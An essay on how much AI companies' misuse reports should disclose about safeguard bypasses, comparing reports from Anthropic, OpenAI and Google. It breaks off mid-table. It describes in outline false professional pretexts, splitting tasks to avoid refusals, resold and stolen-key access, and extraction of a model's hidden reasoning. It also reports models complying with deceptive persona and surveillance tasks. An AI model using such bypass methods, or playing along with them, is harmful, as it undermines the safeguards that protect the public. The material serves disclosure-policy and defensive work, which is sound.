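# How much detail AI misuse reports should give about evading model safeguards

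## What misuse reports are and what kinds of detail they contain

A misuse report is a public account, by an AI company or a security team, of how people used an AI model for harm and what the company did about it. A typical report describes a set of accounts, the fraud, hacking or propaganda they were used for, the help the model gave or refused, and the bans that followed. Many of the people in these reports first had to get past safeguards. Explaining how they did it can help other developers close the same gap, but it can also teach the method to people who did not know it, so report writers must decide how specific to be.

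OpenAI's public series began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which announced that the company, working with Microsoft, had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. By October 2025, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) appeared, the company had acted against more than 40 networks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much longer one, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September 2026. Google's security researchers, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, published one edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in May and a later edition (2026) on 16 November. Most of these documents are collections of case studies, but a report can also analyse many cases together, as Anthropic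 did with 832 accounts it had banned over a year for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

Investigators publish a misuse report at the end of a longer process, and by then they know far more than they include in it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that picks up concerning activity from detection tools, colleagues and outside partners, then works out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. The team then bans the accounts, uses its findings to improve defences, and shares what it has learned.

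OpenAI describes its cases under four headings. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), these are actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. None is reserved for how the person got past the company's defences, so that information appears under different headings. In one 2026 case, OpenAI mentions the use of VPNs (services that make traffic appear to come from another place) under "actor". In a 2025 case, it describes what the model refused, and what the person asked for instead, under "behavior".

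### Who publishes and who reads

Not every developer publishes misuse reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) listed reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none from xAI. Meta reported regularly on abuse of its social platforms but not on misuse of its frontier AI models. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) covered thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks. "Novel risks" is a looser category than misuse, and the project campaigns for the United States to win the AI race. The Chinese figure may also mislead. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, so there may well be reports that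 the public never sees.

Other AI developers probably have the most direct use for the published details. In 2025, OpenAI said that a report by Anthropic had allowed it to connect an influence operation with an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI praised the reporting as timely and detailed but didn't say which details had helped it make the connection. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* urges corporate security teams to use the reports too, for detection, incident response and briefing their boards, and says that too many organisations treat them as background noise.

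Governments have been among the intended readers from early on; OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) mentions the United States and its allies by name. Researchers use the reports as data. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to conclude that attackers mostly use language models to speed up work they already do, and rarely for novel attacks. The reports also help the general public recognise scams, which is why OpenAI's 2026 report includes several pages on the usual stages of a romance fraud.

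Indirect evidence suggests that attackers read misuse reports too. One scam network in OpenAI's October 2025 report had either asked the model to leave out em-dashes or removed them by hand, after months of online discussion about the em-dash as a sign of AI-written text. That discussion was not a misuse report, but people who follow public talk about punctuation to avoid notice would also have good reason to follow a company's account of how it caught someone.

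### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those in a forbidden category. Account checks tie use of the model to an identity, a payment method or an organisation. Regional blocks prevent access from countries where the company does not offer the service. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, often after the misuse has happened, and leads to bans.

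A bypass is any method of getting past a safeguard. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through what someone says to the model, such as a false story about who is asking. Most jailbreaks work for some requests and fail for others. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker.

In access evasion, a person gets to a model that the company does not offer them, which need not involve tricking the model. The simplest method is a VPN, which the people behind the Russian ChatGPT accounts used, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). More elaborate methods involve resellers, who register accounts in bulk under false identities and sell the use of them, or stolen API keys, the credentials with which a company's software calls a model. In one hacking campaign that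 Anthropic describes, the attackers spent roughly three weeks using a key stolen from a victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group also treats access evasion separately, covering "obfuscated LLM access" under one topic and the false-expert stories that people tell Gemini under another.

The distinction matters because one safeguard can fail while another holds. Anthropic's 2026 report includes a researcher in a country it does not serve who reached Claude through rented servers in the United States and spent weeks planning experiments on avian influenza. The regional block had failed. The biology classifiers on the stronger models had not, and the work stayed on two of the company's weakest models, where Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. A report that said only that this person "evaded safeguards" would leave a reader unable to tell which defence needed repair. (The experiments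 were dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends: the same findings could help to spot a dangerous natural strain or to make one.)

Some cases fit neither description neatly. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that its models had refused openly malicious requests, and that the people behind one malware project had instead asked for pieces of ordinary-looking code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone". Splitting up a task to avoid a refusal is a jailbreak under the definition above, because it works through what the person asks. If the person only wanted help with an ordinary script, there was no bypass to report. A single exchange may look the same in both cases, so OpenAI's investigators look at patterns of behaviour over time.

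### Jailbreak papers, advisories and incident reports

Researchers also publish bypasses in jailbreak papers. They invent or collect a technique, test it on several models under controlled conditions and report how often it works. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a security team that turns published attack research into internal reports with a summary, the technical details, the models affected and the attack success rate. Analysts then check whether their detection already covers the technique.

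When a misuse report describes a bypass, someone has already used it against a real service. At least one attacker therefore has the method, and withholding the details will not change that. This makes the case for secrecy weaker than it is for a technique that exists only in a laboratory. How much weaker depends on how many other attackers have the method, which the company may not know.

Misuse reports also draw on different evidence from jailbreak papers. An investigator works from the attacker's traffic, with no control group and no say over what the attacker tried. Sometimes that traffic amounts to an experiment anyway. Anthropic found a lab that had sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, and had then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. The lab didn't publish its success rates, as a researcher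 would have, and Anthropic could see them only because the requests had passed through its own systems. Unlike most jailbreak papers, a misuse report also involves real people. There may be victims, a suspect who will read the report, and an open police investigation.

Vulnerability advisories are related to both, and older. An advisory describes a flaw in a piece of software, including which versions have it, how serious it is and what to install. Finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they first tell those who can fix the flaw and publish after it is fixed or after an agreed period of silence, called an embargo. Misuse reports sometimes include flaws handled this way. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a web administration tool, informed the maker, and described the flaw in its May 2026 report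 without naming the product.

Anyone running the software described in an advisory can install the update. When a misuse report concerns a model on a company's own servers, only the company can change the model, though the report gives other developers a reason to test their own. It is also harder to say when a jailbreak counts as fixed. A patch removes a specific error from the code, but a model that has learned to refuse one false story may accept another.

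Misuse reports are easy to confuse with the serious incident reports that companies send to the authorities under the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories commit to report each serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to include a timeline, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. A company chooses whether to publish a misuse report, and the same event can lead to both kinds of report.

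### An invented case

An invented case illustrates the choices a report's author makes. A fraud group contacts people who have already lost money to scammers, offers to recover it, and collects a fee in advance. (Such schemes exist; OpenAI reported one in 2026 that used fake law firms.) The AI company has already banned the group once, so the group buys resold accounts. When its members ask the model to write messages to victims, the model refuses. They then claim to belong to a profession with an honest reason to ask, and the model helps them.

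Some weeks later the company's monitoring detects the accounts, and its investigators open a file. The file eventually contains the reseller's name, the full conversations, including the exact wording of the pretext, and the results of an internal test that shows why the pretext worked on the model. It also contains two web domains, a payment address and the names of several victims. As far as the company can tell, the pretext works only for this sort of request, so it is not a universal jailbreak. The company can ban the accounts the same afternoon, but training the model to respond more cautiously to the pretext will take weeks. Nobody has yet checked whether the pretext works on other companies' models.

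### Five levels of detail

The detail level of a published account is how specific it is about a bypass, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Level | What the account contains | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fact that it happened | "A fraud group got past our safeguards and obtained help that our model normally refuses." |
| 2 | The family of technique | "The group used resold accounts and gave the model a false professional pretext." |
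| 3 | The mechanism | "The model gave weight to a claimed profession that nobody had verified, and the reseller supplied a new account after each ban." |
| 4 | A partial example | Would add a piece of the real material, such as an excerpt from a conversation. |
| 5 | A working procedure | Would add everything a reader needs to repeat the bypass, in order. |

The case contains two bypasses, the pretext and the resold accounts, and a report could describe them in different amounts of detail, such as level 3 for the pretext and level 1 for the resold accounts. Redaction means removing or generalising details before a text reaches a wider audience. It usually moves a passage down the scale, for example by replacing an excerpt from a conversation with the name of the family it belongs to.

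The scale measures how much detail a report gives, not how dangerous that detail is. A level 3 account of a mechanism that nobody had thought of may be more dangerous than a level 5 account of a flaw that the company fixed a year ago. The danger also depends on the reader's skill. In software, someone who understands a flaw often still has to write difficult code to exploit it. A jailbreak is mostly ordinary language, so someone who understands why it works may need little extra effort to produce a working version, and a practised reader may be able to work out most of the level 5 detail from a level 3 account. This is the best reason to be careful with level 3, even though it is the level at which an explanation becomes useful to people who build safeguards.

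Danger is discussed in terms of uplift, which is what an attacker can do with a technique or a model that they could not do, or not as easily, without it. Misuse reports mostly discuss the uplift that the model gave. OpenAI, for instance, found no evidence in its 2025 malware case that its models had provided capabilities the actors could not have found in public sources. This can differ from the uplift that a published description of the bypass would give its readers. In the invented case, the group may have gained little beyond better-written messages, but someone with worse intentions could gain much more by trying the same pretext on a stronger model.

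The scale does not cover the two domains and the payment address in the file. These are indicators of compromise, technical traces of a particular attacker that defenders can search for or block. NIST (2017), the American standards agency, lists indicators separately from attackers' techniques among the kinds of threat information that organisations share, because an indicator identifies an actor, while anybody can use a technique. The number of indicators in a report is therefore separate from its level of detail about the bypass. A report could print a hundred domains and stay at level 1, or print a complete working procedure without any domains.

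A fraud case in Anthropic's 2026 report shows that publishing indicators of an operation is a separate decision from publishing how to evade safeguards. The company published domains, a network address and app identifiers belonging to a network of deceptive dating apps, and privately gave Apple and Google the indicators that only they could use. None of the published indicators would help a reader get Claude to play a false persona.

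The reseller's name is hard to classify because it can be both an indicator and part of a working procedure. Another AI company could use it to look for accounts from the same source, but a would-be customer could use it to buy access.

Whoever writes the report on the fraud group therefore has to go through the file item by item and ask, at each level of detail, who can act on the information and how. A bank can block the payment address. A rival developer can use the level 2 sentence to search for resold accounts, and the level 3 sentence to test whether its own model accepts unverified claims about a user's profession. A second fraud group can run the same test. Before adding an excerpt from the conversation, the writer has to ask which of these readers could use it to do something that the level 3 sentence did not already allow.

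## What AI companies have published and withheld

Seven reports from three companies, published between August 2025 and September 2026, show how differently companies decide what to publish and withhold. The earliest is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), whose main case is a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and extort them. Google Threat Intelligence Group published reports in November 2025 and May 2026, and OpenAI published reports in October 2025 and February 2026. A third OpenAI report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), came out in June and is the narrowest of the seven, covering two covert propaganda campaigns. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the last and longest, and its chapters differ so much that they need separate rows in a comparison.

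The levels below refer to the most specific account of a bypass of an AI company's own safeguards.

| Report and cases | Detail level | What else the company printed | What it withheld or shared privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025: data extortion | 3, with a simulated example | Stages of the attack; simulated ransom notes | Indicators, shared with partners |
| OpenAI, October 2025: malware | 3 | Kinds of code the model wrote | Prompts; indicators, shared with partners |
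| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025: false pretexts | 4 | The order of refusal, pretext and answer | Most of the wording |
| OpenAI, February 2026: smear campaign | No bypass described | A summary of the refused plan | Scam victims' details; bystanders' comments |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026: false persona, pooled accounts | 4 | Names of eleven tools | Name of a product with an unknown flaw |
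| OpenAI, June 2026: two influence campaigns | 2 (VPNs only) | What the model refused or limited | Full prompts |
| Anthropic, September 2026: cyber | 3 for stolen keys, nothing on jailbreaks | Workflows, malware names, indicators | Names of most victims and some vulnerable products |
| Same report: influence and surveillance | 2 to 3 | Names of firms and state bodies | Some full lists of accounts |
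| Same report: biology | 3 | Some virus names; the Claude models used | Institutions, countries, some agents |
| Same report: weapons | 2 | Components the actors built | Which requests got through, and how |
| Same report: dating apps | 2 | Domains, a network address, app names | Store-specific indicators, sent to Apple and Google |
| Same report: distillation | 4 | Names of seven labs; traffic volumes | Most of the techniques |

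These levels are judgements, and a strict reader could change several of them by one level. But the companies clearly give much more detail about what attackers did with a model than about how they got it to help.

### Long on the attack, short on the bypass

The cyber chapter of the September 2026 report is the clearest example. Anthropic sets out an eight-stage sequence used by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, from finding leaked passwords to selling the stolen data. It also describes how a Chinese-speaking group had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in commercial security products. Most of the cases include lists of domains and network addresses, and an appendix covers the reusable instructions, called skills, that attackers wrote for their AI agents. The chapter has almost nothing on why Claude complied despite its safeguards.

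Anthropic does explain how attackers gained access. A French-speaking hacktivist built a tool to find and use API keys that companies had exposed by accident, and ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal got one AI vendor's testing system to reveal its keys, then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not name any of those companies.

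A stolen key gives a person access to the model but does not bypass its safeguards, and a reader cannot tell whether the person then used a jailbreak. They may not have needed one, because much of an intrusion consists of commands that a system administrator might also run, and a model given one step at a time may have little reason to refuse. Anthropic may also have known of jailbreaks and left them out, but it does not say whether it did.

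Anthropic had given more detail a year earlier, when it described the extortion case of August 2025. The attacker in that case gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story that the work was authorised. Anthropic published a simulated version of the file, with bracketed descriptions replacing nearly all the content, and did the same with the ransom notes. The simulated file shows defenders what such a file looks like and which parts it has, but an attacker would still have to write the important content.

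Over the same year, Anthropic became more open about indicators. It shared the indicators from the extortion case with partners but left them out of its published account. In 2026, it published indicators for most of its cyber cases.

OpenAI handled its case of Russian-speaking malware developers similarly. It left prompts out of its account and shared the indicators with industry partners. The account does list, in some technical detail, the kinds of code the model wrote after refusing the openly malicious requests, and classifies them using a framework for describing how attackers use language models.

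However, OpenAI also says which direct requests the model refused, so readers can compare them with the list to see roughly where the line between refusal and help lay in 2025. Someone planning similar work could use that to decide what to ask for without seeing any prompts. The five-level scale rates an account like this at 3 because it explains how the workaround operated, but most of its value to an attacker may be in the examples of what worked.

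### Biology: a stated rule and the text beneath it

The biology chapter of Anthropic's 2026 report contains the most explicit withholding rule in any of these documents. Anthropic says it is leaving out the names of research institutions, the countries where the activity took place, and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved".

Anthropic keeps to this for institutions and countries, but its record on biological agents is mixed. In the first case study, it names chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and says which of the virus's properties the researchers proposed to enhance. In the second, on highly pathogenic avian influenza, it specifies the H5 viruses. In the third, it gives only a group, the orthopoxviruses, which includes the smallpox virus. It names no particular toxin from the venom and toxin projects in the last two cases, and describes a viral protein in one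 of them only by the type of disease the virus causes. Anthropic is also uneven in how much it says about techniques. It outlines the planned chikungunya experiments in two sentences, without a protocol, and says less about the methods in the orthopoxvirus case.

Most readers would take a "biological agent" to be the virus itself, and on that reading the first case study breaks the rule. If "specific" instead refers to a strain, a gene or a mutation, Anthropic followed the rule throughout.

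The breach probably helps an attacker little, since governments and health agencies publish lists of dangerous pathogens. It may matter more to the scientists. Anthropic says that the people in these cases are working researchers, that it does not assert they intended harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could put them at risk. But it also says that the chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, and it describes the aim of the grant application. Few laboratories can fit that description, and a specialist might narrow them down without knowing the country.

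Anthropic is more open in this chapter about its safeguards than about the science. It names the Claude models that the avian influenza and orthopoxvirus researchers used. It describes a platform for life scientists that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. It also says that its biology classifier largely did not impede the venom and toxin projects, and that this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

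These details show which broad kind of work the classifier was never meant to stop, though not how to get a refused answer out of Claude. A trained scientist might find that more useful than a jailbreak. Anthropic had a reason to disclose the gap, which is its main evidence that a classifier cannot distinguish good intent from bad in this field and that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to verified users.

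### Weapons, dating apps and surveillance

Anthropic applies a different policy to conventional weapons. It names the country in all six cases (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) but keeps the accounts of evasion at level 2. The group in Yemen, which was developing guided rockets, hid the purpose of its software and split the work across sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. Anthropic doesn't say which requests succeeded or how the group worded them.

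It is much more specific about what the actors built. One Chinese researcher produced a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the suite's default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Anthropic says it recently launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development, so at least some of the gaps may have closed before publication.

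In the dating-app case, both Claude's safeguards and the app stores' failed. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it had recognised the harm in its reasoning. The operation involved about 4,700 invented personas and at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Anthropic described this serious failure frankly without printing the instructions.

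Anthropic gives more detail on how the apps got through the stores' review, outlining several ways they hid features from reviewers. It then lists "the review-evasion details described above" among the things it shared directly with Apple and Google, so the public text already contains, at least in outline, some of what the company presents as private. Anthropic did not publish the identities of the publishers behind the store listings, which a store needs to find the remaining apps.

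Anthropic admits failure most readily in the chapter on surveillance. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of phishing pages and spyware, but its safeguards were less consistent when the same person asked for smaller, harmless-looking pieces. In a case connected to Chinese security organs, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. When the user tried again, Claude helped produce guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

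Anthropic doesn't say what changed between the two requests, which a developer would need to know to test another model. Its account of this jailbreak stays at level 1, with only a refusal, another attempt and a success. The influence cases are slightly more informative. Anthropic reports that the operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same capability, and that a Russian operator in the Central African Republic gave a politically loaded scoring system neutral labels after Claude had flagged it. Both accounts identify the type of technique but omit the replacement words.

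### Distillation: the most specific account of a bypass

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and legitimate, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a lab does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. The labs in its report particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, which Anthropic tries to protect because it is valuable for training.

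Anthropic prints several sample prompts that labs used to extract this reasoning. It also explains how two of the labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, got around one of its protections, and says it was still introducing new defenses against such tactics when it published the explanation. It withheld other techniques, describing those in the report as only a small sample of the ones it had seen.

This chapter describes a bypass in far more detail than any other chapter does. It also names all seven labs and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

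The decision has a reasonable defence. Claude's hidden reasoning is of little use to an individual. It becomes valuable in bulk, and collecting it in bulk takes many accounts, so the organisations best placed to exploit the method are other AI labs. At least two labs already had the method, and Anthropic found that several labs used the same networks of resold accounts, through which a working method could easily spread. One more published description may add little danger. But a lab that had not yet found the method could have learned of it from the report, and Anthropic doesn't say how many such labs there might be.

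### Google: its own model and other people's software

Google has published more of what attackers typed than OpenAI has. In the November 2025 edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini for help with a compromised system and was refused. The attacker asked again under an innocent pretext, got useful information, and then used the same pretext for phishing and other tasks. Google names the pretext and quotes two short phrases from the prompts. It also describes an Iranian group that used academic pretexts, and quotes a few words from them.

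Google follows each case with a note headed "Mitigations", saying it has strengthened both its classifiers and the model. It also observes that the attacker's questions would have been harmless if the story had been true, so a model that refused everyone who told that story would fail honest users. Google says the changes help Gemini refuse such attacks, but gives no refusal rates from before and after the changes.

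The same edition reproduces two complete instructions that a piece of Russian malware sent to Qwen, an openly available language model. Neither contains a way around the model's safeguards. The malware asked for ordinary-looking computer commands and used the answers to do harm. A report can therefore print a full prompt without teaching readers anything about safeguards, though even a paraphrase of a good pretext can teach them a lot.

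In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a three-sentence false persona that a group it tracks as UNC2814 had used on Gemini. Google calls the method simple in the caption and notes that it had discussed this kind of persona in earlier posts. This time, Google doesn't follow the example with a note on mitigation or say how much help Gemini gave in response.

Google was more careful with the unknown flaw in a web administration tool, and left out the product's name. It did publish the type of product, the security check that the flaw defeats, the general type of programming mistake behind it, and that an attacker first needs a valid password. An experienced researcher might be able to list candidate products from these details. Google doesn't say whether the maker had released an update by the time it published. If no update was available, that alone would explain why Google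 left out the name.

The contrast makes sense if the question is who would have to deal with the consequences. Google can watch for the persona in its own traffic and retrain Gemini, but it cannot install an update for everyone who runs the administration tool. However, a persona that works on Gemini may also work on another company's model, which Google cannot watch or retrain.

Google gives even more detail about evading access restrictions. A table in the May 2026 edition names eleven tools of five types, for purposes such as pooling accounts, registering them automatically and disguising the browser, and explains how an attacker would use each type. Some of the tools are public software projects that also have legitimate users. Google suggests that AI providers look for the network traces that such services leave. Another provider would need the names to do so, but a beginner could also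 use the table to find tools.

Naming the tools raises the same problem as naming the reseller in the invented fraud case. Anthropic made the opposite choice in its distillation chapter, which does not name the services that sold access to Claude, including one that Anthropic says the Chinese lab MiniMax ran through a shell company.

### OpenAI: reporting the refusal

OpenAI's 2026 reports focus on requests its models refused. In the February report, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

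OpenAI summarises the six parts of the refused plan and matches several of them to hashtags and posts that its investigators found online. It had no bypass to describe, because the user had done the planning elsewhere. Other developers can still learn from the case that a refusal by one company may simply move the work to another model. The user's other reports described Chinese police operations that ran Chinese models on their own computers, where no American company could refuse requests or monitor use.

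The February report also shows how OpenAI treats personal information. It reproduces a letter in which scammers demanded money from a victim, an internal status report on several victims, and a forged lawyer's membership card, with details removed and a label attributing the redactions to OpenAI's investigators. It blurs uninvolved people's comments on a magazine's Instagram post but leaves the operation's comments readable.

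In June 2026, OpenAI gave even less space to bypasses, disclosing only that the two groups of accounts had reached ChatGPT from China through VPNs. It also described two examples of limits that held. The models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. When a user asked for a concept for a system to monitor public opinion, the model wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it.

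The most likely explanation is that the campaigns involved little trickery. One wrote comments claiming that data centres raise electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs. These are ordinary political opinions, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse to write them. The comments were harmful because a network of false identities posted them, and that network may not have been visible to the model.

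When a report doesn't mention a jailbreak, it is hard to tell whether the company was being cautious or nobody needed one. A single sentence, such as "we found no attempt to get around a refusal", would clear this up without revealing sensitive details.

### Rules that might explain the pattern

The companies don't set out general criteria for these choices, so readers have to infer them from what they published. Anthropic seems to have weighed severity more when deciding what to say about viruses and toxins than when deciding what to say about its own defences. The explicit rule on withholding details covers biology, and the accounts of evasion in the weapons cases are among the vaguest. But the most detailed account of a bypass is in the distillation case. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can help people gain dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, without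 any of Claude's safeguards. If that is right, distillation is one of the graver harms in the report.

Companies also seem more willing to publish what is already public. Google's persona belonged to a family that Google had written about before. When Anthropic described how a Russian espionage group attacked people through hotel WiFi, it referred to a July 2026 report on the same method by Microsoft's threat intelligence team.

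Anthropic's cyber chapter treats two cases inconsistently, however. Anthropic doesn't name the security product in which the Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws. But it does name WordPress, the website software in which the French-speaking hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and it briefly describes the type of flaw. It doesn't say whether WordPress's developers knew about the flaw or had fixed it. By the standard Google applied in May, Anthropic should have waited for a fix before naming WordPress.

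Companies do not always fix their own gaps before publishing details. Google's November 2025 edition pairs each pretext with a claim of improvement, but Anthropic described the distillation method while it was still developing its defences. When it published the extortion case in August 2025, it had only begun to develop a classifier for that kind of activity. It may have used the simulated instruction file for this reason, since the file showed defenders the pattern without giving attackers the text.

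Privacy explains much of what companies withhold, but how far Anthropic protects a person's identity appears to depend on whether it accuses them of wrongdoing. It withholds even the countries of the biologists, whom it does not accuse of meaning harm. It does not name two student hackers, but it describes their studies and careers closely enough that acquaintances might recognise them, and it identifies a propagandist by a former job that very few people can have held. This distinction is defensible, but it relies heavily on the company's own judgement of guilt, which no court has tested. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it blurs bystanders but leaves the operators' posts legible.

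Commercial interest is the hardest motive to judge from outside. All seven labs in the distillation chapter compete with Anthropic, and a detailed account of what they did supports its case against them. OpenAI published a fourteen-page report on two campaigns that it placed in the lowest category of a standard scale for the impact of influence operations. One opposed the building of data centres, which OpenAI depends on, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. The company says the campaigns matter for what they reveal about the operators' intentions. That may be true, but OpenAI might have given less space to a campaign of the same size against another industry.

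Anthropic reports that engineers at Zhipu, one of the seven labs, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards got in the way. They switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. Anthropic names Opus 4.6 but not the other company's model. It also doesn't name the competitor whose model answered the biology questions Claude would refuse, or the other AI providers in the dating-app case.

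In the biology and dating-app cases, Anthropic says that it passed the details to the developers concerned, which is close to coordinated disclosure. A company looking only for an advantage would have named those developers publicly. But Anthropic did name its own model, and anyone who reads the report now knows that a well-resourced lab compared the safeguards of several leading models and chose Opus 4.6 from among the Claude models.

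## Judging how much a detail would help attackers

A detail about a bypass helps an attacker only if it changes what the attacker can do. Naming Opus 4.6, for example, saves some time for someone who had been trying the wrong model, but someone who had already compared the Claude models learns nothing from it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had to decide how much detail to print in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for which they ran twelve known jailbreaks against eight openly available models. They distinguish information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially cuts the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

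Six questions help in judging how much a detail would help attackers. Is the technique already public? Does it still work? Does it work on other models? How many harmful tasks does it make possible? How much skill does it take? Could a reader work out what the report leaves out? Asking them in this order saves work, because a technique that everybody has, or that no longer works anywhere, needs little further thought.

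### Six questions, in order

A writer has to check whether a technique is public at the level of detail the report will use, because a family of techniques can be common knowledge while only one group has the wording that currently works. Even when the exact wording is circulating, a company can help attackers by confirming that it works. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Emma Stevens of the security firm Bitsight describes the early trade in jailbreak prompts as noisy and unverified, and notes that many of the prompts didn't work. If a company prints one of these prompts and reports that it succeeded, attackers no longer need to test it themselves.

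It is easiest to check whether a bypass still works for the exact version in the file. After one jailbreak in June 2026, described below, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but a reader who changes the wording may get past it more often.

Old techniques also stop working much sooner on some models than on others. Maple and colleagues took all their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Across the eight models, these attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the sample is small and the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.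 But a writer can't assume that a well-known technique no longer works.

The variation between developers is even wider. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study by the testing organisation FAR.AI, searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks. It found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that these jailbreaks combined simple techniques that anyone could look up. It also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a model is safe. Because models differ this much, a company that has fixed its own model may be publishing a method that works on a competitor's.

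Transfer also matters because attackers can look for jailbreaks on their own computers, where no company monitors the traffic. A guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and that then worked on frontier systems. If a published technique works on an open-weight model, no developer can update all the copies that people have already downloaded.

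The more harmful tasks a bypass opens up, the more kinds of attacker can use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two lesser kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak opens up a specific dangerous behaviour. The pretext in the invented fraud case is narrow, so it could mostly help other fraudsters.

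It is easy to confuse skill in the harmful field itself, such as knowing which of ten suggested software flaws is real, with skill in using language models. A well-made pretext can replace skill with models but not skill in the field, so it may greatly help a competent hacker who is bad at prompting and do very little for a beginner. Maple and colleagues also considered whether attackers in a given field mainly lack information or material resources. A description of a bypass can't supply a laboratory, but it can open access to knowledge, which is one reason they looked especially hard at the category of indiscriminate weapons.

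Skilled people may not need a misuse report to evade safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Keeping a technique secret delays people this skilled by a few hours, but it may delay everyone else much longer.

The hardest of the six questions is whether a reader can rebuild the missing parts. In the FAR.AI study, a search with expert guidance found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two susceptible models as a random search did. Naming the family of a technique also gives readers guidance, because they then know where to look. The study didn't use published reports as its guide, so the size of the effect could be quite different, but naming the family probably also makes the missing parts easier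 to find.

The reader may also be a model. In February 2026 the UK institute published an automated method that improves an attack using only the target model's responses, and CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find again. Someone with a level 3 account and a tool like this needs less detail from the author than someone working by hand. Before publishing, a company can give the draft to a colleague who never saw the case, and to a capable model, and see how much of the bypass each can recover from the text alone.

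### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

The closest thing to a common scale for these judgements is Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026. The company wrote it with members of Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations a stronger model for defensive security work. CJS grades a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain carries as much weight as any two of the others together, going by the points reported in *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an article on the draft by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

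| Axis | Points | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
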